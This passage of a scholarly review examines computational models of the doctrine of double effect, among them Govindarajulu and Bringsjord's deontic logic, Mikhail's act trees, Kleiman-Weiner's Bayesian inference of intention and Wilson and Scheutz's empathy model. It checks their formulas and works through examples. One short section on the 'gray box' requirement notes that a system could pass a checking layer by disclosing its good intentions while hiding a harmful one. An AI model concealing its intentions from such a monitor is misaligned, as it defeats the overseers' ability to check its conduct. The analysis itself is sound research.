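| F2 | `Γ ⊢ Σ(y=t+1 to H) [Σ(f in α_I) μ(f,y) − Σ(f in α_T) μ(f,y)] > γ` | The net utility of the act exceeds the threshold |
| F3a | `Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g,y)) ∨ I(a, t, ¬Holds(b,y))`, for some good g that the act starts or bad b that it ends | The agent intends at least one good effect |
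| F3b | `Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b,y))` and `Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(g,y))`, for every bad b that the act starts and good g that it ends | The agent intends no bad effect |
| F4 | `Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b,t1), Holds(g,t2))` | No bad effect is a means to a good one |

The triangle in F4 stands for "is a means to". The table shows one of four versions of F4. The other three cover harms and benefits in which something is not the case, such as the five not being dead.

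Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add a remark to F3a, not expressed in the symbols, that F2 must still hold when we leave out all the good effects except the intended one. This is sensible. Suppose Hank throws the switch only to save his dog, which is on the main track with the five. The survival of the five then cannot justify John's death, because Hank was not trying to save them.

The printed formula for F1 does not match its explanation. An act is forbidden if the agent ought not to do it, which is written in the logic as `O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(...))`. The printed condition puts another "¬" in front of this and requires that no proof of the result exist. An act therefore passes if there is no proof that it is *not* forbidden. If lying is forbidden in the description and the description is consistent, there is no proof that lying is not forbidden, so lying passes. An act fails if the description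 includes a statement that it is not forbidden.

There are two ways to repair the formula. Deleting the extra "¬" allows an act unless it can be proved from the description that the act is forbidden, while changing "⊬" to "⊢" allows it only if it can be proved that the act is not forbidden. The two versions differ when neither can be proved, and a robot meant for dangerous work should perhaps use the second, stricter one.

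### Removing everyone involved in the harm

The program tests whether a harm is a means to the good effect by deleting every statement that mentions a person or thing involved in the harm. The fluent `dead(P3)`, for example, involves only the person P3, while `married(jack, sister(mary))` involves Jack, Mary and Mary's sister. If the good effect no longer follows after the deletion, the harm was a means; otherwise, it was a side effect.

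The formula for this has a slip too. It has two parts:

```
⊗(Γ,θ) = the statements in Γ that contain no term in θ
Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t2)
```

Here `⊙(f)` is the set of things involved in the harm f, and g is the good effect. The first line gives the description with those things removed. The second line subtracts that result from the full description, which leaves only the statements that mention them. Applied to Footbridge, the printed formula would keep the facts about the man on the bridge and discard those about the trolley. Without the trolley facts, the prover could not show that anyone on the track dies, so the man's death would not count as a means and the shove would pass. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the shove fails, so their software presumably leaves out the "Γ −".

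With that correction, the test also gives the doctrine's verdict in the two harder cases, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not run them. In Loop, deleting the man lets the trolley travel round the loop and kill the five, so he is a means. In Man-in-front, deleting Jack leaves the rock in place and the five still survive, so he is not a means. A programmer can describe Jack as heavy or put him on the side track without changing this result, which was not true of the 2009 rules.

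The test also avoids the form of the closeness problem that affects Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test on Loop, because the program removes the whole man even if the programmer names his death instead of the collision.

But deleting every statement about the man removes too much. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition is "far from perfect" and becomes less intuitive when the harm and the good involve the same object. For example, a vaccination might make a child immune but leave her arm sore. The soreness involves the child, so the program deletes every statement about her and can no longer prove that she is immune. It therefore counts the soreness as a means to her immunity, although the soreness contributes nothing to it. The same happens with any side effect on the person the act helps.

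The result can also depend on how the programmer names the act. In the simulation, the act is `switch(trolley, track1, track2)`, which mentions no person. If the programmer had called it `turn_trolley_towards(P3)`, deleting P3 would have deleted the act too. The trolley would have gone straight, and the program would have classified P3's death as a means.

Like HERA, the test permits the crew of the overloaded boat to throw a man into the sea. If we delete him from the description, the boat is no longer overloaded and the other three live, so the test counts his drowning as a side effect. The test can detect that a person is useful to the agent's plan, but not that he is an obstacle to it.

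### The switch and the push

In the simulations, two people are on the main track instead of five, with P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5. The trolley starts at time 0 and moves one position at each step. In the simulated Bystander case, the agent can switch the trolley from position 3 of the main track to position 0 of the side track, where P3 is at position 3. In the simulated Footbridge case, the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of the main track. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

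| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulae in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate the story without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the story with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | Holds | Fails |
| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both acts together, so the whole experiment took a little over four seconds of computing. The push passes F1 because nothing in the description forbids pushing people. It fails only F4, the test for means, so that test accounts for the entire difference between the two verdicts.

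The short run times come from two small descriptions and are weak evidence about larger ones. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge, no procedure can decide for every set of first-order statements whether a given conclusion follows. This is a particular difficulty for F3b, which requires that there be *no* proof that the agent intends the harm. A prover that has found no proof after a minute might still find one if it ran longer.

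The program derives the agent's intention to save P1 and P2 from an obligation to save them that the programmers wrote into the description. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive the obligation from something more basic. They defend writing it in by comparing it to experiments that explicitly ask people to save the potential victims. But Hauser and colleagues, whose first two cases they use, asked only whether the act was permissible.

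The obligation also fits poorly with the doctrine. In Footbridge, the agent ought to save two people and intends to, but may not do the only thing that would save them. In Bystander, the doctrine allows Hank to do nothing, but this obligation does not.

### Does F2 count the lives saved?

To work out F2 by hand for the switch, suppose the agent acts at time 3, the horizon is time 10, and a person counts as dead from the moment the trolley reaches him. The trolley reaches P3 at time 6, so he is dead at five moments, from 6 to 10, which gives −5.

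The printed formula adds the utilities of the fluents that the act starts and subtracts those of the fluents that it ends. Throwing the switch starts one death, P3's. It ends none, because P1 and P2 never die, so the formula does not count the lives saved. The sum is −5, which is below 0.5, and the act fails. If we count only the direct effect of the switch, which is to change the trolley's track, the sum is 0 and the act still fails.

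To count them, the program has to compare the story with and without the act. If the trolley goes straight on, P1 is dead from time 4 and P2 from time 5, which gives −7 and −6, or −13 in total. The switch improves this total by 8. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated both versions and say the simulation helps to compute F2, so they probably made this comparison.

F3a has the same gap. No fluent in the simulation has positive utility, so the only effect that counts as good under the formula is the end of a death. Since throwing the switch ends no death, F3a as printed cannot hold either, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that it does. Berreby and colleagues had the same problem in 2015 and needed separate rules for prevention.

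The corrected comparison still counts the moments people spend dead rather than the number of deaths, so a later death weighs less than an earlier one. The table shows what happens if more people stand where P3 stands.

| People on the side track | Horizon | Total without the switch | Total with the switch | Difference | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −13 | −5 | +8 | Holds |
| 2 | 10 | −13 | −10 | +3 | Holds |
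| 3 | 7 | −7 | −6 | +1 | Holds |
| 3 | 10 | −13 | −15 | −2 | Fails |

With a horizon of 7, the agent may kill three people to save two, only because the three die slightly later. With a horizon of 5, nobody on the side track has died yet, so the number of people there makes no difference.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine. This is true of F3b and F4, which must hold at every moment up to the horizon, but not always of F2. With three people on the side track, a longer horizon makes F2 harder to meet, but with one person, each extra moment adds 1 to the surplus and makes F2 easier to meet. A programmer could avoid this by counting each death once. The threshold of 0.5 would then require only that the act save at least one more person than it kills, which is less than the "large" or "significant" surplus in the verbal versions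 of the doctrine.

### The wish not to face the choice

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also give a fifth condition, for which they cite a 1988 article by the philosopher Haig Khatchadourian. If the act has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. The simulations leave this condition out because reasoning about what the agent would prefer and do in circumstances that do not exist takes a lot of computation.

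They explain the condition as meaning that "the action is unavoidable", but that is a separate requirement. Suppose Hank could have stopped the trolley with a brake but throws the switch instead, while wishing he were somewhere else. His wish is sincere, but John's death was avoidable. The four formal conditions don't rule this out, because none of them compares the act with a less harmful alternative. The New Catholic Encyclopedia's rule that an agent should get the good effect without the bad one if he can would rule it out.

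A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), adds the missing condition, which has two parts. The agent must desire to be in a different situation, and it must believe that in a different situation it would not perform the act. The different situation must offer at least one act that is not forbidden and has no bad effects.

The second part is a counterfactual, so they need a rule for proving counterfactuals. To prove "if φ were true, ψ would be true", the program searches the description for a set of statements that is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. Their example starts with the statements that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. To prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human, the program can drop the statement that he is human and keep the general law.

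However, the rule does not specify which statements to drop. The program could instead drop the general law and keep the statement that Socrates is human. It would then prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would still be human. Because the program can prove both counterfactuals from the same description, an agent could pass the test of reluctance even though the program can also prove that the agent would perform the act anyway. Pearl's procedure, which Pereira and Saptawijaya adapted, is stricter because it fixes the background circumstances first and then changes a single event.

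For the two trolley dilemmas, deriving the agent's desire took about 0.78 seconds and deriving the counterfactual took 8.378 seconds, far longer than any check in the original simulations. In the worst case, the program has to search every possible subset of the formulae in a description, and a description with 39 formulae has about 550 billion subsets.

The derivations assume that agents do only what is not forbidden and, outside a dilemma, choose an act with only good effects. It follows almost immediately that the agent would not kill anyone in a better situation. But the assumption applies to all agents, so the program would presumably derive the same conclusion about a man who was delighted to have an excuse to kill John.

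### What a system has to reveal

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose that a programmer can either build a new system around their conditions or add the conditions to an existing system as a layer that checks it. The layer needs information at every moment about what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this the gray box requirement.

A black box, which takes in observations and produces actions without showing what happens in between, cannot meet this requirement. Two self-driving cars with the same utilities can take the same action in the same situation, yet only one complies with the doctrine because the other intends the harm. The layer could query a system for its intentions, but would then depend on the system reporting them truthfully.

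We cannot infer intentions from utilities alone either. Winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think that an intention depends at least on the utility of an outcome and the perceived chance of achieving it, but they do not specify how the two combine.

An act passes F3b unless the description *proves* that the agent intends a harm, so a system that discloses its good intentions but not a bad one will pass. The gray box requirement therefore has to cover all of a system's relevant intentions, but the layer cannot check whether the system has disclosed them all.

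Some existing systems come close to meeting the requirement. For example, a STRIPS-style planner builds plans from actions with stated preconditions and effects. The user gives it an explicit goal, so its intention is known. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest a simpler test for means in such planners. One effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action produces the other effect.

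This test fails to count the terror bomber's killings as a means. Suppose he plans to bomb civilians and then demand surrender. The demand ends the war, but it works only if civilians have died. The test requires the harm to be a precondition of an action earlier than the one that produces the good effect, and here the deaths are a precondition of the same action. The test can also wrongly count a harm as a means. If one step requires a harm, that harm counts as a means to any good that a later step produces, even if the two steps are unconnected.

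Systems that only maximize a reward need more changes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss partially observable Markov decision processes, which model agents that choose actions to maximize expected reward when they cannot observe everything. A programmer would have to break each state of the world into parts, to distinguish good effects from bad ones, and add explicit goals to serve as intentions. They sketched both adaptations but did not report running either.

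### Who was first?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that their formalization covers the doctrine of triple effect and that they have achieved "the first computational simulations of the doctrine". It is unclear whether "the doctrine" here means double effect or triple effect.

If Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mean double effect, the claim is wrong. Their paper does not cite Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs of 2007 and 2009, which came earlier. Even if those programs do not count because their programmers wrote the labels by hand, Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program did not use such labels. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves list that program and Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual one as earlier implemented work.

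If they mean triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya were still earlier, with their 2009 version of Loop. The 2017 simulations do not test triple effect, because double and triple effect give the same verdicts on the switch and the push. Distinguishing them requires a case such as Loop, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not simulate.

It is also doubtful that their conditions cover triple effect. They say that the ban on harmful means covers it, but that ban forbids Ned to throw the switch in Loop, which Kamm's doctrine can permit. The obvious way to get her verdict, dropping F4 and keeping F3b, would allow a harm to serve as a means if the agent does not intend it. But it would also permit the push, which Kamm's doctrine forbids, because the push fails only F4. The program cannot show that the agent who pushes the man intends to hit him, because the only intention it derives is to save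 the two people on the track.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program is the first of those discussed so far to check the doctrine in a logic with separate operators for belief, obligation and intention. It is also the first to derive the agent's intention from its duty.

### Sacrificing oneself

Suppose Ian jumps from the footbridge instead of shoving the man. His body stops the trolley, so his death is a means of saving the five. F4 therefore forbids him to jump, even though most people would call him a hero.

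Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe a revised doctrine in which bad effects may serve as a means if the agent knows that they are confined to the agent itself. The revised conditions on the act and its utility require only that the agent *believe* that the act is not forbidden and that it does enough good.

The exception requires knowledge, and in this logic an agent can know only what is true. If Ian jumps, mistakenly believing that nobody is below, his belief does not excuse the harm to the person he lands on. He must also know that the person harmed is *himself*, which raises the problem of the knife again. A robot might know that its plan will destroy unit 7 without knowing that it is unit 7, and carrying out the plan would then not be self-sacrifice. Philosophers call beliefs about oneself as oneself *de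 se* beliefs, and the logic needs a special operator for them. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave this operator out of the simplified logic for which they sketch a proof procedure.

The exception applies only to the ban on harmful means, so the agent must still not intend any bad effect. Ian's whole plan is for the trolley to hit him. If that means he intends it to hit him, the revised doctrine still forbids him to jump. It permits the jump only if "intends" covers his goal and not the steps he takes to reach it.

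The act must also do more good than harm. If every death counts as −1, a mother who dies to save her only child does as much harm as good, so the revised doctrine forbids her sacrifice. To permit it, a programmer would have to give her death less weight than the child's, or let the mother do so herself.

The exception is also too narrow to repair a fault in the 2017 test for means. Suppose Hank sprains his wrist while throwing the switch, and the programmer gives the injury a small negative utility. To test whether the sprain is a means, the program deletes every statement about Hank, including the one that he throws the switch. With that statement deleted, the people on the main track die, so the program classifies the sprain as a means of saving them and forbids the act. The new exception does not help, because John also dies and the bad effects are therefore not confined to Hank. The program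 thus permits Hank to throw the switch and kill John only if Hank is not injured in the process.

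## Models that work out the intention themselves

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program derives the agent's intention from a duty that the programmers wrote into the case. People who read about Hank are not told of any such duty, yet most of them form a view about what he was trying to do. Cognitive scientists have built models of how people do this. The models aim to predict human judgments, including those that depart from the doctrine.

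Working out an agent's intention is difficult because the same movement can fit several intentions. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) mention someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has suddenly stood up. People may blame the agent more if the aim was to hit her than if it was to answer a question.

### Mikhail's act trees

In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail proposes that people work out the structure of an act before they judge it. They do this quickly and without noticing, in four stages:

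1. For the temporal structure, the reader puts the agent's acts and their effects in order, counting from the moment when Hank throws the switch.
2. For the causal structure, the reader adds links that the story leaves out. If it says only that a man is standing on the side track, the reader infers that the trolley will hit him and that the impact will kill him.
3. For the moral structure, the reader marks each effect as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
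4. For the intentional structure, the reader presumes that the agent is pursuing the good effect, unless something in the story suggests otherwise. Whatever leads to that effect is a means, and the other effects are side effects.

The result is an act tree. Its trunk runs from the agent's first movement, through the means, to his goal, and side effects branch off it. The table describes in words the trees for Bystander and Footbridge from Mikhail's lecture slides. The letters stand for unspecified lengths of time, and 0 is the moment when the agent throws the switch in Bystander or throws the man in Footbridge.

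| Place in the tree | Bystander | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Throwing the switch (0); turning the train (n) | Touching the man (−m), a battery; throwing him (0), a battery; causing the train to hit him (n), a battery |
| End | Preventing the train from killing the men (n) | Preventing the train from killing the men (n + o) |
| Side effects | Causing the train to hit the man (n + o), a battery; homicide (n + o + p) | Homicide (n + p) |

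In Footbridge, Ian touches and throws the man to make the train hit him, and that collision saves the five. In Bystander, Hank throws the switch to turn the train, which saves the five, and the collision plays no part in saving them.

Mikhail thinks people tacitly know two legal rules, a prohibition of intentional battery and the principle of double effect, and he uses them to explain the two verdicts. Battery is, roughly, harmful contact without the person's consent. Ian commits three batteries as means to his end, while Hank commits one as a side effect, which double effect can justify.

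The man's death is a side effect in both trees, so Mikhail can avoid the closeness problem. He doesn't have to show that Ian intends the man to die, because Ian intends the collision, and the collision is already a battery. But the theory then needs a rule about consent, since somebody who shoves a man out of a trolley's path also touches him without permission.

The trees may also help explain why people object to Footbridge more than to Loop. In Loop, Ned never touches the man, so the tree would have only one battery among the means, the collision, compared with three in Footbridge. But neither rule makes three batteries worse than one, so this explanation would require adding to the theory.

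Mikhail drew the trees himself. He places his work at the highest of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, computational theory, which specifies what a system has to work out. The second level covers the steps the system takes to do so, and the third covers the hardware. For example, "a cash register adds up prices" is a theory at the highest level, but it doesn't contain enough detail to build a cash register.

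Mikhail (2011) stated the account more formally in *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*, but a computer needs more than a formal definition of battery to identify one in a paragraph of English. In a comment from the same year, *Emotion, Neuroscience, and Law*, he still listed how the brain computes representations of battery among the main questions for future research. The second stage is probably the hardest to automate, because it depends on a reader's general knowledge of trolleys and bodies. In the programs described so far, the programmers did that stage by hand.

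### Would he still have thrown the switch?

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a computer model that represents each case as an influence diagram. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions, the states of the world they affect, and the value of the results to the agent. The model assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

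To identify what the agent intends, the model removes nodes from the diagram and recalculates the best choice. If the choice changes, the agent intends what those nodes represent; otherwise, they represent a side effect. If the choice changes only when several nodes are removed together, the agent intends what the smallest such set represents.

Suppose that each death is worth −1 to Hank and the effort of throwing the switch is worth −0.1. Throwing it gives −1.1 and watching gives −5, so he throws it. If the model leaves out the man on the side track, the values are −0.1 and −5, and Hank still throws the switch, so the man's death is a side effect. If the model leaves out the five instead, the values are −1.1 and 0. Hank would then leave the switch alone, so he intended to save the five.

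In Loop, leaving out only the man's death again doesn't change Ned's decision, but leaving out the collision does, because nothing would then stop the trolley, and Ned would get −5.1 for throwing the switch and −5 for watching. According to the model, Ned intends to hit the man but not to kill him. The model can explain why people object more to Loop than to Bystander only if it counts being hit as a harm in itself. Mikhail makes the same choice when he treats the collision as a battery.

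Pereira and Saptawijaya use a counterfactual test of whether the five would live without the harm. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues test whether the agent would still *act* without it. The difference matters when the agent has wishes of his own. A man at the switch might want the five to live and the one to die. Either wish alone would make him throw the switch, so his choice changes only if the model leaves out both, and the model therefore counts both outcomes as intended. HERA's modeller has to list such a second intention, but this model derives it from what the agent values.

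The test cannot capture Kamm's distinction between acting in order that a harm occur and acting because it will occur, since in both cases the agent would not act without the harm. Ned would not throw the switch if the trolley were going to miss the man, so the model classifies the collision as intended.

The answer can also depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues represent the five people as one group. If each person had a separate node, with the values above, Hank would still throw the switch to save two people after three were removed, but he wouldn't throw it to save one. Any four of the five people therefore form a smallest set whose removal changes his choice, so the definition gives five different answers about whom he means to save.

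The model evaluates a whole series of choices, so it can also handle plans. In a case that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the side-side track, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty one. Someone who sees the agent throw only the first switch might think she is sacrificing five people to save one. The model infers that she also intends to throw the second switch and that nobody will die. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expected people to find throwing the first switch permissible, but did not report asking them.

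### From an act to a degree of permissibility

An observer has to infer what Hank values from what he does. The model uses Bayes' rule for this. It starts with a probability for each kind of person Hank might be, then raises the probability of the kinds who would be likely to throw the switch.

In the published settings, there is a 10 percent chance that Hank wants as many people as possible to die. Otherwise, there is a separate 5 percent chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. The value he places on each track is also multiplied by a random factor. Because of this factor, if Hank wants everyone to live and there are five people on one track and one on the other, he saves the five with a probability of 5/6. The table shows the calculation for Bystander, ignoring the small penalty for acting.

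| What Hank wants | Probability beforehand | Probability that he throws the switch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to live | 0.812 | 5/6 | 0.677 |
| Everyone to die | 0.102 | 1/6 | 0.017 |
| The five to live and the man to die | 0.043 | 1 | 0.043 |
| The five to die and the man to live | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.737. The second and third rows, in which Hank intends the man's death, contribute 0.060 of this. Given that he threw the switch, the probability that he intended to kill the man is therefore 0.060 / 0.737, or about 0.08.

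The model turns this probability, P, into a degree of permissibility and combines it with the number of lives:

```
intention part = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × ((1 − P) − 0.7)))
lives part     = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (lives saved − lives lost)))
permissibility = 0.8 × intention part + 0.2 × lives part
```

Both parts lie between 0 and 1. For Bystander they are 0.82 and 0.77, which gives a permissibility of 0.81. The next table adds three other cases. All these figures are hand calculations from the published settings, not published results.

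| Main track / side track | P | Intention part | Lives part | Permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five / one | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| One / one | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| One / five | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Hank's brother / five | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

In the third and fourth rows, Hank kills five people to save one. When the one is a stranger, the observer suspects that Hank wanted the five dead, because someone who wanted everyone to live would rarely do this. When the one is his brother, Hank may have acted out of love for him instead. The observer initially gives a 55 percent chance that Hank follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, under which his brother counts as much as 30 strangers. After Hank throws the switch, that chance rises to 78 percent, and the observer mostly stops suspecting that he wanted to kill.

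This is a plausible account of how people think about Hank, but it differs considerably from the doctrine. The proportionality condition applies to well-meaning agents too, and by a simple count of lives it forbids killing five people to save one brother. In the model, the number of lives at stake matters mainly as evidence of intention. If the observer were certain that Hank did not intend to kill anyone, he would score at least 0.71 however many people he killed, because the intention part alone would contribute that much.

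### Eleven tracks

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model against the judgments of 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Every case used the simple forked track from Bystander. Each track held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, in 11 combinations. After reading that Hank had thrown the switch, participants said whether this was morally permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also moved a slider to show whether he believed that all lives count equally or that only loved ones count.

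People found the act more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. They found killing the brother less permissible than killing a stranger, and saving the brother less permissible as the number of deaths grew. In every combination, they were more likely to think that Hank acted to save than to kill, which fits the presumption of good intentions in Mikhail's fourth stage.

The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97. It has five free parameters, but a version with three did nearly as well, at 0.95, so the fit is not just a result of having many parameters to adjust. However, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no test on cases they didn't use to set the parameters.

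A more serious limitation is that none of the 11 combinations involves harm as a means, because on a plain fork nobody's body stops the trolley. The experiment tests how people infer malice from a choice between two groups, which is only one part of what the doctrine requires. To test the distinction between means and side effects, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that people judge Loop less permissible than Bystander, and they check only that the model predicts the same ordering.

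Footbridge would be a useful further test. By the removal test, Ian in Footbridge intends to hit the man but not to kill him, as Ned does in Loop, and the numbers of deaths are the same. The model would therefore give the two cases the same permissibility, but in Hauser and colleagues' survey far more people accepted Loop. Something else, perhaps the physical contact, must explain the difference.

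### Adding empathy

Answers also vary with who is on the track. *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements* (Wilson and Scheutz, 2015) attributes this variation to the empathy people feel for the victim.

They first built a model without empathy. It describes the consequences of an act as a series of states, each with a list of facts, such as that the trolley is moving or that one person is dead. Each fact has a utility, which the model multiplies by a number greater than 1 if the fact is a means to the agent's goal. The model then adds up the utilities, and the option with the higher total is more permissible. A shove always has a negative utility, and in Footbridge the multiplier makes it more negative because the shove is a means. The model has no absolute ban, so saving enough lives could outweigh the shove.

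Wilson and Scheutz compared the totals with Mikhail's permissibility ratings for six trolley cases and found a correlation of 0.949. The cases that most people accepted scored above doing nothing, and those that most people rejected scored below it. One case, which 48 percent of people accepted, scored about the same as doing nothing. The model matched the ratings best when it used both the multiplier and different utilities for different facts.

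The correlation rests on only six cases, and Wilson and Scheutz ranked the utilities by intuition. They also marked by hand which facts were means, because the simulation meant to find them was still unfinished. Early tests of the simulation covered only Bystander. The correlation therefore does not show that a program can identify harmful means, though it supports the idea that people give them extra weight.

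Wilson and Scheutz rank their utilities in equal steps but also require five deaths to be exactly five times as bad as one. These requirements conflict because one death is only two steps above five deaths in their ranking but more than five steps below zero. The model also adds up the utilities of the facts in every state, so it counts a death again in each later state, much as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formula counts the moments that people spend dead.

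To add empathy, the model multiplies each utility by a further weight, which is the product of three numbers. The first, for cognitive empathy, is always −1, because the person on the track is presumably afraid. The second, for emotional empathy, rises with how closely the agent is related to that person. The third, for the motivation to help, is largest for a two-year-old. Wilson and Scheutz explain that the third number is negative so that it cancels the minus sign of the first, but their printed formula makes it positive, which would turn every death into a benefit.

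With the sign corrected, suppose for illustration that a death's weight doubles if the victim is the agent's child and doubles again if the victim is two years old. The death of the agent's two-year-old son would then count four times as much as the death of an adult stranger. If that outweighs the five deaths on the main track, the model ranks leaving the switch alone above throwing it.

Wilson and Scheutz tested this on data from April Bleske-Rechek and colleagues, who had asked people whether they would throw the switch, varying the age of the man on the side track and his relationship to the participant. The model's preference for acting had a correlation of 0.85 with the percentage of participants who would throw the switch. In a second comparison, the man on the side track belonged to the participant's own group, the other five belonged to a wider version of that group, and participants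 could also sacrifice themselves. The model ranked the three options in the same order as the participants.

Empathy could explain both results, but they also fit the view that people have special duties to their families and groups, whatever they feel. Wilson and Scheutz acknowledge that they need more evidence that the effect comes from empathy. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explain a similar pattern through a norm of valuing loved ones. Both explanations could be right, since Bleske-Rechek and colleagues asked people what they would do themselves, whereas Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked people to judge someone else.

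Mikhail doubts that emotion produces such judgments. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues had used 25 "personal" and 19 "impersonal" dilemmas in a brain-imaging study, and regions associated with emotion were more active during the personal ones. By Mikhail's count, 22 of the personal dilemmas described purposeful battery or murder and two more described rape or sexual battery, while only one impersonal dilemma involved purposeful battery. He concludes that people first classify an act as battery, rape or murder, and then respond emotionally to that classification.

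His count is a good reason to doubt that the study separated emotional judgments from calculating ones, but it doesn't show whether the emotional reaction or the criminal prohibition came first. Societies may have made these acts crimes partly because people find them so upsetting, which would produce the same overlap.

### A general definition of intention

Kleiman-Weiner later worked with the computer scientist Joseph Halpern on a definition of intention that applies beyond trolley problems. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by an epistemic state, which consists of a set of causal models that might be true, a probability for each model, and a utility for every way the world could turn out. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of his action if he would not have taken the action had it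 made no difference to whether that outcome occurred.

For a single outcome O, this idea can be written as a comparison of expected utilities (EU):

```
EU(a) ≤ the highest EU of any alternative,
        with O fixed at the value it would have after a
```

With O fixed in this way, the agent gets the same result for O whatever he does. If some alternative is then at least as good as *a*, he had no sufficient reason to do *a* apart from O, so he intended O.

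With the same values as before, throwing the switch in Bystander is worth −1.1 to Hank. If the five were going to survive anyway, watching would be worth 0 and he would watch instead, so he intended their survival. If the man were going to die anyway, watching would leave six people dead and be worth −6. Hank would still throw the switch, so the man's death is a side effect. In Loop, the same comparison implies that Ned intends the collision but not the death, so the closeness problem remains, and the modeller has to decide whether the collision or the death counts as the harm.

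Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately. It depends mainly on how much more likely the agent's act made the outcome than some alternative would have. In their example, six people are in danger and an agent can pull a lever. Five will die either way, but pulling the lever reduces the sixth person's probability of death from 1 to 0.2. If the agent does nothing, he is not to blame for the five deaths. His degree of blame for the sixth is 0.8, as long as pulling the lever is no more burdensome for him than doing nothing.

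An agent is less to blame if the alternative had a high cost. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. The difference he could have made is 1, the highest possible. His degree of blame is this difference multiplied by (N − extra cost) / N, where the modeller chooses N and a larger N gives the cost less weight. If N is 10 and the extra cost of losing his life is 9, Bob's degree of blame is 0.1.

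In both Bystander and Loop, throwing the switch raises the man's risk of death from 0 to 1. If the costs are also equal, the agent is equally blameworthy in both cases, and only the agent's intention can distinguish them.

This definition conflicts with Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's claim that two self-driving cars with the same utilities could act alike although only one intends the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent's utilities, beliefs and options together determine what it intends, so the cars could differ in intention only if they also differed in what they believe. Anyone who thinks that two agents alike in all these respects could still have different intentions needs a different definition, perhaps one that refers to the plan each agent followed.

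The definition can in principle apply to a machine that has learned its behaviour, but nobody has written down such a machine's utilities or causal model. An experimenter could try to estimate them from its choices, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' observer does with Hank. The experimenter could also change the situation so that the act no longer affects the outcome, for instance by putting a barrier in front of the five people, and see whether the machine still throws the switch. This test works only if the machine recognizes what the barrier does. Otherwise, a machine that was trying to save the five would still throw the switch, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had never intended to save them.

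All these models also need somebody to draw the causal diagram. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) starts instead from visual scenes in which agents and objects move and interact. Its model combines an intuitive theory of physics with an intuitive theory of mind to infer what an action reveals about the agent's mental states and what part it played in causing the outcome. Three experiments tested the model's numerical predictions of people's moral judgments. The model automates part of Mikhail's second stage, but for scenes that people watch rather than stories they read.

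## Language models given double-effect dilemmas

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to continue passages by training on a huge amount of text. Its developers then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Programmers don't write rules about means and side effects into it, but researchers can still test whether its answers follow the doctrine's distinctions, much as Hauser and colleagues did with people. They change whether the harm is a means, keep the rest of the story as similar as they can, and compare the answers.

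### One story in eight versions

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, built an early test of this kind with new stories instead of trolley cases. Each story comes from a causal diagram with three settings:

- The harm is either a means to the good effect or a side effect of the same act.
- The harm either depends on what the agent does or would happen anyway.
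- The agent either acts or fails to stop somebody else from acting.

The settings combine into eight versions of every story. OpenAI's GPT-4 filled in the agent, the act, the good effect and the harm, and the researchers' software combined them. This produced 50 scenarios and 400 test items.

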